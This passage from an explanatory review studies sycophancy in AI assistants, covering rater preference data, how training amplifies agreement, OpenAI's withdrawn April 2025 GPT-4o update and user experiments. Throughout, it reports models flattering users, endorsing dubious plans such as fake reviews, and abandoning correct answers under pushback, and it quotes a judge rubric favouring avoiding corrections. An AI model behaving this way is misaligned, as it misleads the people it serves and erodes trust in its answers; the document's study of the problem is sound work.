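| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | 52.5% |

The last column is a better guide than the gap to what a preference model could learn, because a model can't learn anything about agreement from pairs of equally agreeable answers. Even so, 59% is lower than the 66% that research on selective exposure would suggest. One reason may be that two chatbot answers often differ only in how gently they raise an objection.

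The real preference could be somewhat stronger than these figures indicate. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the grading with two other models, the preference for agreeable answers appeared in every dataset with all three graders. But any two graders' judgments of which answer was more agreeable, or whether the two were equal, matched only 54% to 61% of the time. If the grading errors are random, they make the preference look weaker than it is.

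### Deserved and undeserved agreement

Raters often preferred agreement when the user deserved it. This table gives the gap in percentage points for different kinds of claim. A negative number means raters leaned towards the less agreeable answer.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
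| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own traits | – | – | -7.7 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding agreement could cause problems even when the agreement is deserved, because a preference model trained on many such examples might learn to reward agreement in general.

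The figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the most worrying. In one of the researchers' examples of a moral problem, a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould until her daughter fell ill plans to ruin his ratings using several accounts. A good answer takes her anger seriously but says that the extra reviews would be fake. If the figure is right, Chatbot Arena voters in her position would quite strongly prefer an answer that went along with the plan.

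The figure is imprecise, though. The study reports every group with more than 100 comparisons but doesn't give each group's size. With only 100 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 14 points.

The result for unsupported beliefs about oneself goes against the idea that people always want to hear that they are right about themselves. But it doesn't test self-verification, because the group includes both people who wrongly think they are geniuses and people who wrongly think they are stupid. The other two datasets had too few such claims to compare.

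In pairs where the grader flagged exactly one answer as too agreeable, raters chose that answer 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. The grader is somewhat too strict, since in all 24 cases where its label differed from the majority of human judges, it had flagged an answer that they accepted. The agreement in some of the flagged answers that raters chose may therefore have been reasonable.

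Raters were more consistent about the opposite mistake, in which an assistant challenges a user who is right. When only one answer did this, raters chose the other 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 59% in HH-RLHF and 61% in Community Alignment. An assistant that can't tell whether a user is right could learn from these choices that it is safer not to object.

### Why the datasets differ

Chatbot Arena voters rate answers to their own prompts, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of the user. Overall, both groups preferred agreement at almost the same rate, 59%, though the voters should have preferred it more if having a personal stake were the main reason. They preferred it much more only on invalid moral claims, where a person probably has the most to defend. This gives a little support to Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but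 only from one small part of the data.

Community Alignment's smaller gap is harder to explain. A larger share of its claims are about morals or the users themselves, but the gap is still smaller when all three datasets are compared on the same kind of claim. Language doesn't explain it either, since the gap was only 0.7 points among the English examples.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the dataset's annotators may have thought more carefully about values because the project set out to study values. But the annotators were told to go by personal opinion, which doesn't seem like an instruction to resist flattery. The answers may also have been more alike, since both answers were equally agreeable in 70% of the pairs. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have different raters, with different instructions, judge the same pairs.

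The user's attitude also seems to matter. In Chatbot Arena, when users made valid claims, the gap was 21.8 points if they seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 if they seemed open to it. When users made invalid claims and seemed open to disagreement, voters leaned 3.5 points towards the less agreeable answer. When the stakes were high, the gap was larger in Chatbot Arena but smaller in HH-RLHF, which fits the mixed results on stakes in research on selective exposure.

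### How a slight preference could grow

Under the idealised training rule from Shapira and colleagues, even a 56% preference for agreement can have a large effect. Another way to write the rule is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

In this version a small β means strong pressure towards high scores, so a β of 0.1 is the same as an optimisation pressure of 10 in the earlier examples. Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, so its reward is higher by ln(56/44), or 0.241.

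With β at 0.1, training multiplies the weight of the agreeing answers by exp(2.41) = 11.1. Their weight rises from 0.20 to 2.23, while that of the corrections stays at 0.80. The assistant now agrees in 2.23/(2.23 + 0.80) = 74% of its answers.

The main omission here is the reward for truth. The 6 points in Sharma and colleagues' analysis are the effect of a feature when everything else, including truthfulness, is equal. But if the user is wrong, the correction is more truthful. Suppose being true adds 0.30 to its reward. The correction then scores 0.06 more than the agreeing answer, and agreement falls from 20% to 12%. If the misconception is so convincing that raters can't tell which answer is true, the correction loses the 0.30 and agreement rises to 74% again.

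The pairs in which the grader considered exactly one answer too agreeable give a more realistic basis for the estimate. Raters saw both answers in full, so their choices already include whatever credit they gave for truth. With the same β, undeserved agreement would rise from 20% to 68% using the Chatbot Arena figure, 86% using HH-RLHF, and 23% using Community Alignment. Small differences between datasets change these results a lot, and the calculation assumes that every agreeing answer gets the same score.

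Shapira and colleagues prove a more general condition that allows scores to vary. Training increases agreement if the average of exp(reward/β) is higher over the agreeing answers that the untrained assistant would write than over its corrections, and reduces agreement if it is lower.

This is nearly the same as comparing average rewards when pressure is weak, but a few very high-scoring answers can decide the result when it is strong. Suppose every correction scores 0.2, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% are charming and score 1. Agreeing answers score lower on average, at 0.1. Under weak pressure (β = 1), agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. Under strong pressure (β = 0.1), it rises from 20% to 99%, nearly all of it from the charming answers.

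How often raters prefer agreement isn't enough to predict whether optimizing against a preference model will make an assistant agree more or less, even when the optimization is weak. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is obviously dangerous. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons. But the average reward depends on the log odds of winning, which are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and -4.60 in the tenth. The average is about -0.09, so a preference model that fits these choices would give corrections the higher average reward.

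Shapira and colleagues also measured rewards from publicly available preference models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or had the user question the answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, so the models usually favoured the truth.

They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the theory. It also means an average over all questions can hide the ones where training does harm.

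### Advice without a correct answer

Many people ask chatbots for advice on problems that have no factual answer, such as how to deal with a difficult colleague. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measure how far assistants go to protect a user's self-image in these conversations. They use a test, ELEPHANT, to look for behaviour such as comforting the user without criticism, avoiding direct advice and accepting a doubtful premise. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o calls the user's intention to clean up "commendable", while a human reply says that visitors should take their rubbish home.

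On open-ended questions, eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers on average, compared with 22% for people who answered the same questions. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of answers, compared with 60% for people. The human replies aren't necessarily better, since some people who ask for advice need comfort.

Cheng and colleagues also applied the test to preference data. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, preferred answers in four datasets were slightly more socially sycophantic than rejected ones. This agrees with Meta's own findings. Training could have magnified this small preference into the large gap between models and people, but the models may also have learned to validate people before they were trained on human ratings.

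### Sycophancy before preference training

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The table shows how sycophantic each model was before and after preference training.

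| Behaviour | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image (ELEPHANT) | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. None of the changes was close to the jump from 20% to 74% in the example, although a model that already sides with the user 92% of the time has little room to get worse. Much of the social sycophancy appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned from example answers. On the ELEPHANT test, they scored 41% to 53% after pre-training and 75% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning.

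This is strong evidence that preference training isn't the only cause, and it probably wasn't the main one in these models. It doesn't show that raters are indifferent to agreement. Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies siding with the user, and measured how strongly different training texts produced it. In all three models' preference data, preferred answers produced the pattern more strongly than rejected ones. The fine-tuning examples produced it about as strongly as the preference data did, but there were 7 to 43 times as many of them.

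Ratings may also have influenced those examples. Yang and colleagues note that stronger models wrote many of them, and those models had been through preference training. One company's raters' taste for agreement could therefore spread to another company's model without the companies sharing any preference data. The developers of the strongest models don't publish copies from each stage of training, so outside researchers can't check whether preference training matters more for those models. Sharma and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but both were already present when it began.

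Later training without ratings can also add to the problem. OLMo 3's final stage rewards answers that an automatic check can verify. During that stage, the rate at which the model sided with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

### Automated judges and user profiles

Companies also use AI models as judges in place of human raters. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude 2's preference model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. A company that wants a kind assistant might tell the judge to reward kindness, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this could make the assistant sycophantic.

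They picked 20 values, such as empathy, courtesy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the instructions called for it. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using judges that followed either these instructions or ones favouring the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the copies agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers when the judge emphasised the value, 37.9% when it was neutral and 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite. Emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. The average difference was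 only 0.3 points after 10 steps and grew as training continued.

The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a judge's instructions can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do. Someone could notice the problem by reading the instructions, which is easier than finding a slight preference in thousands of human choices.

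An assistant can also become more agreeable after training, when it is given information about the user. In a separate test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message designed to invite undeserved agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7.0 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were fictional and their profiles unusually clear, so the effect may be smaller for real people. But many assistants now remember things about their users, and an assistant that knows a user's politics or profession can guess what she would like to hear before she gives her opinion.

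## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on users' ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

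### The new reward

OpenAI uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

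For example, suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. The main reward scores a candid answer 0.5 points higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 10%, the candid answer scores 0.9 × 0.5 - 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 points higher overall. If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, and reinforcement learning can turn even a small lead into a strong habit of flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

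OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Some of this is closer to self-verification than to praise.

### Good test results and uneasy staff

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions. The results of both tests looked good. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed over 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users preferred the answers of the updated model, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

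The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of both. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should get more of them, whether or not its answers are better. Return visits are a more independent measure, but people can also come back because the model flatters them.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone. But sources told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

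OpenAI already had guidelines against its models flattering people, but its release process included no test for flattery. The company released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively and calling them geniuses. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would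 follow.

### What a thumbs-up measures

A thumbs-up is a quick judgment by the person who received the answer. It gives no reasons and usually comes before the person has acted on the advice. Praise should therefore be rated well, since people in a hurry tend to choose it and the person being flattered believes it more readily than onlookers do. If a chatbot praises a woman's plan to quit her job, she can give it a thumbs-up immediately, and that rating stays in the data even if her savings run out six months later.

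Other features of the button might favour agreement less. People rate one answer at a time instead of choosing between two, which seemed to weaken the preference for agreement in research on selective exposure. Rating is also optional, so the people who do it may not be typical. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful despite its risks.

The staff testers were more like outside raters. They judged the model as part of their job, probably had no plan or poem of their own at stake, and knew the company's guidelines. Their unease fits the prediction that outsiders will penalise some flattery that recipients reward. But they were also recipients, because they wrote their own prompts, and their experience with earlier versions might explain their unease just as well.

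### Why users complained

If people simply loved flattery, users should have welcomed the update. The A/B test fits that account, but the complaints don't.

Part of the explanation may be that some people liked the update and others disliked it. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the preference in the A/B test, but if 55% of users preferred the new version, the other 45% would be 225 million of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Even a small fraction of them could make a lot of complaints.

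The praise may also have been too extravagant, which puts off even people who like themselves. Someone who thinks her question is ordinary will probably doubt an assistant that calls it brilliant. The person who asked about soggy cereal already knew the idea was bad, so the compliment only showed that the chatbot would praise anything. Once such examples were public, other users had reason to discount their own compliments.

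*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users called ChatGPT's sycophancy a by-product of training, while others thought OpenAI had deliberately made the chatbot agreeable to keep people engaged. Anyone who believes the second explanation has reason to distrust ChatGPT's compliments, because they would serve OpenAI's commercial interests.

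A user could also have liked individual answers but disliked the assistant overall. Someone might give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up in the morning and be tired of encouragement by the evening. This is consistent with OpenAI's first account, in which the company said it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries go further, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Neither account gives measurements. OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison of two versions that differed only in the thumbs reward. OpenAI has also seen ChatGPT's memory of users worsen the effects of sycophancy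 in some cases, but has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and it was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI added the extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only in April, so that reward can't explain why the March version flattered people. Earlier versions may have learned from these ratings in some other way, since OpenAI says in its first account that it uses such signals to teach its models.

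The case is therefore good evidence that users can rate a model highly in tests even when its maker considers it too sycophantic, but weaker evidence that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the sycophancy.

### The protests over GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days Altman brought the older model back as an option for paying users. He told Platformer that the company had "screwed some things up", and that it had assumed almost everyone would be happy with an upgrade without considering how attached some people were to GPT-4o.

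OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying users needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. That figure probably includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the share among paying users was probably higher. OpenAI said some business and education customers kept access until 3 April.

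The campaign to save GPT-4o continued. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes an October proposal for OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that would let others run it. Developers can still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

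GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but the protests weren't necessarily a demand for agreement. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian PCWPlus report on OpenAI's own figures, gives the rate of sycophantic answers in targeted tests as 14.5% for GPT-4o and under 6% for GPT-5. The change also brought a colder tone, a loss of choice and, according to some users, worse answers. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, so the protesters weren't asking to keep it.

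*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without 4o, "he's not Rui". Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights (28%, compared with 15% of other posts), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. Some of the anger was therefore probably about the change being forced on users.

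For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model sorted the posts and identified 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Each post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 30.6% |
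| Users' rights | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

Agreement isn't a separate category here, so we can't tell from the figures how many people missed the agreement. Some may have missed it without saying so, or described it as empathy. The posts also come from a small number of very active campaigners, with 381 accounts in Lai's data and 6,270 in Wu's.

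### Attachment or agreement

If people were attached to a familiar model, they should object to losing it even when the replacement agrees with them just as much. If they mainly wanted agreement, they should object only when the replacement agrees less, and an equally agreeable model from another company should satisfy them.

Later protests suggest that familiarity matters. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes users mourning a much newer model and calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* reports similar anger about the retirement of ChatGPT's voice modes. A new voice needn't change how often an assistant agrees with users. The GPT-5.6 protests are less clear evidence that familiarity matters, because GPT-6.2 might also be less agreeable or worse at what those users wanted.

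Some people valued GPT-4o for its criticism. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases a user who relied on it for sharp critiques of fiction and said GPT-5 pretended to have read the story. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes complaints about weak reasoning alongside a Japanese user's comment about losing "a friend of my heart".

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the #Keep4o protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That seems too simple, given how many people complained about the effect on their work or their rights. Attachment and agreement are also related. Users in Lai's study praised GPT-4o for supporting them without judgment, and months of validation may be one reason they became attached to it.

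An experiment could test whether people object to losing a familiar assistant or to losing its agreement. It would randomly give people either an agreeable or a candid assistant for a month, with both equally warm, and then switch everyone to an assistant with a new name and style. The new assistant would be agreeable for half of each group and candid for the other half. If only familiarity matters, all four groups should object about equally. If agreement matters, the people who lose it should object most, and those who gain it might be pleased.

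### User feedback since the withdrawal

After the April update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if A/B tests looked good. Whether the first promise helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. HH, the version released in April, had done well on daily return visits, so counting visits over a longer period might not have exposed the problem. Asking people months later whether the advice had helped would be a better test.

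OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure in the other direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. According to a newspaper story on Magzter, Altman told staff late in 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. This approach had greatly increased engagement, and he thought the company had dealt with its worst effects.

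OpenAI also used feedback from users who liked GPT-4o when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings could make ChatGPT friendlier without making it agree with users more, provided that it still corrects them when they are wrong.

In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users thought ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, although the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much weight it gives to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training its current models.

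## Experiments in which people choose between agreeable and candid assistants

Users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the April update, but within days others complained that it praised them too much. Approval may therefore stop rising once an assistant is agreeable enough. Several experiments published in 2026 help test this because participants talked to assistants that differed mainly in how much they agreed with them.

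People prefer a default assistant, meaning a model without extra instructions to agree or to challenge, to one that is noticeably more critical, but they don't seem to want one that agrees even more than the default does. This explains most of the apparent conflict between experiments. In some, people clearly preferred the more agreeable assistant, and in others they were indifferent or slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

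### Agreement compared with criticism

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts about a personal conflict, such as a dispute over household chores. Reddit users had judged each author to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

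People rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, the gap was 0.46 points on a scale from 1 to 7, an effect size (d) of about 0.33. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot also gave 13% higher ratings for how likely they were to use it again. The disapproving chatbot still scored fairly well, averaging about 5 out of 7 if the 0.46-point gap is 9% of its average rating.

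These experiments had no neutral chatbot, and the researchers note that people often took neutral replies as agreement. They also found that their agreeing chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did. The live experiment is therefore closer to comparing an ordinary assistant with a harsh one than with an unusually sycophantic one.

The harsh chatbot also had to disapprove whether or not the person deserved it. Someone who left a former friend off a guest list after years of insults could reasonably give a low rating to a chatbot that called the decision unjustified. This doesn't explain the results for the Reddit posts, where most readers had agreed with the disapproving reply and participants still preferred the other reply.

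In one study from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had a short conversation about it with each of three assistants, labelled Models A, B and C. One affirmed the person's views, one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the person's reasoning. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views, and neither of the others was chosen by more than about 25%.

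Of the people who chose either the affirming assistant or the more popular of the other two, 69% chose the affirming one. This is close to the 66% that the research on selective exposure suggests for a choice between two articles, although these people had tried the assistants before choosing.

People who chose the affirming assistant did so for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its advice. They were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective.

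All the assistants ran on GPT-4o, which tends to validate people even without instructions. So for the neutral assistant, Ibrahim and colleagues had a model remove any validating language from each reply. This made it less agreeable than ordinary GPT-4o. The result is good evidence that people prefer affirmation to none, but it doesn't show whether they want more than an ordinary chatbot gives them.

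The preference seems to outlast the novelty of a new assistant. In another of the studies, people had 12 conversations with the same assistant over three weeks. People with the affirming assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did. They also felt increasingly understood by it, though they became slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Some heavy users told TechRadar that a chatbot's validation eventually felt hollow, but three weeks may be too short for that to happen.

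### Agreement beyond the default

Three experiments included an assistant with its default behaviour, so they can be used to test whether people like an assistant more when it agrees more than usual. In one, the psychologists Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behaviour. Lee (2026), a Korean blogger, reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that people liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Lee also reports that the default model had much the same effect as the validating one.

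With about 146 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. The validating chatbot could therefore have been somewhat more popular than the default without Hall and Hart detecting it.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compares four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be mildly or very sycophantic. The researchers ran each version through standard tests, then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions.

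The table shows how often each version validated users in the ELEPHANT test and how often it answered correctly after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The last two columns show how much higher participants rated each version than the accuracy-first version on five-point scales.

| Version | Validated the user | Right after repeated challenges | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
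| Accuracy first | 50% | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 78% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Very sycophantic | 94% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The default was much more agreeable than the accuracy-first version, and people liked it much more and trusted it 0.52 points more. The very sycophantic version was even more agreeable, but its ratings for satisfaction (0.12 points lower) and respect (0.03 points higher) did not differ significantly from the default's.

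These participants weren't knowingly choosing a less accurate assistant. They discussed opinions, and the researchers measured accuracy separately, on factual questions the participants never saw. Someone who talks to the very sycophantic version about plastic bags has little chance to discover that it would give up nine out of ten correct answers under pressure.

In the most precise test, Conlon and Schwardmann gave each participant ten of 30 decisions, such as estimating a tax bill. Participants used the default chatbot for some decisions and the more supportive version for others. Arguments favoured the person's leaning 62% of the time with the default and 77% with the supportive version.

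People rated the more supportive version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. The researchers also asked whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation, and acted on one of these answers for a randomly chosen 1% of participants. About 65% wanted the same one. This share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more supportive version, a difference that could be due to chance.

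These differences are tiny. Half the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, which people rated 0.18 points more useful. That is nearly three times the effect of the extra agreement, so a company that wanted higher ratings from these users would have gained much more by improving the model than by making it more supportive.

The default version in this experiment seems typical of the market. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less one-sided than the default version, and none was as one-sided as the supportive version. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best.

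### Other explanations for the levelling off

The experiments differ in many ways besides how agreeable their assistants were, and some of these differences could make approval seem to level off when it doesn't.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* had only about 50 people per version, and the margins of error on its satisfaction ratings were between a quarter and a third of a point, so an advantage of 0.1 points for the very sycophantic version could easily have gone unnoticed. But a small sample can't explain the results from Conlon and Schwardmann, who had about 5,000 conversations with each version. Their margin of error for enjoyment was 0.03 points, small enough to rule out any meaningful gain from extra agreement in their tasks.

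Ratings can also level off because they are near the top of the scale. The default version in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction. Many participants must already have given it the top score, so they couldn't have rated a more agreeable version any higher. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, average ratings were about 3.5 out of 5, which left plenty of room for the supportive version to score higher.

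The type of task is harder to dismiss. Someone estimating a tax bill mainly wants the right number, while someone describing a quarrel with her sister may want to hear that she behaved well. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that agreement could matter more for decisions that involve a person's identity or ego. In Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), the University of Michigan also reports that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues.

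Hall and Hart's experiment is the best check on this, because people talked about their own relationships and still liked the default chatbot about as much as the validating one. But the experiment was fairly small, and each person had only one conversation. The evidence that approval levels off is therefore strongest for practical decisions and weakest for personal problems, where people probably have the most to gain from agreement.

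Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could also have been more interested in good advice than in approval because their choices affected real payments in 24 of the 30 tasks. But nobody in the policy discussions stood to gain from a correct answer, and extra sycophancy didn't increase approval there either. Research on selective exposure also casts doubt on this explanation, since having something to gain or lose didn't reliably change what people chose to read.

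A more serious problem is that an assistant that disagrees may also sound cold, and people may object to the coldness. The accuracy-first version had instructions to be respectful, but the researchers didn't vary tone and agreement separately. They say they can't tell which of the two lowered its ratings.

Other experiments suggest that tone isn't the main reason people prefer agreement to criticism. In one of the experiments with Reddit posts, the researchers wrote each reply in both a warm, informal style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly affect how people rated the reply's quality or whether they would use the AI again. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their assistants the same instructions on tone. Rathje and colleagues separated validation from facts in political conversations and found that enjoyment depended mainly on validation.

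However, tone could still explain why approval stops rising once an assistant is more agreeable than the default. The supportive chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was also more flattering. Its users might have liked the extra agreement but found the flattery irritating, so the two effects cancelled out. This would fit Sun and Wang's finding that an agreeing chatbot seemed more authentic when it didn't pay compliments. An assistant that agreed more often without flattering users might continue to gain approval, but none of the three experiments that included a default assistant tested this.

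Averages can also hide disagreement between users. If half of them rated a very agreeable assistant 0.3 points higher than the default and the other half rated it 0.3 points lower, the average wouldn't change. Such disagreement seems plausible, because nearly half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose an assistant other than the affirming one. An assistant that remembers its users could learn to agree more with those who like agreement, even if the average user doesn't want more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann's data could help check whether users differ in this way, since each participant used both versions several times.

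### What people say they want

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people, when asked what they wanted from AI, mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

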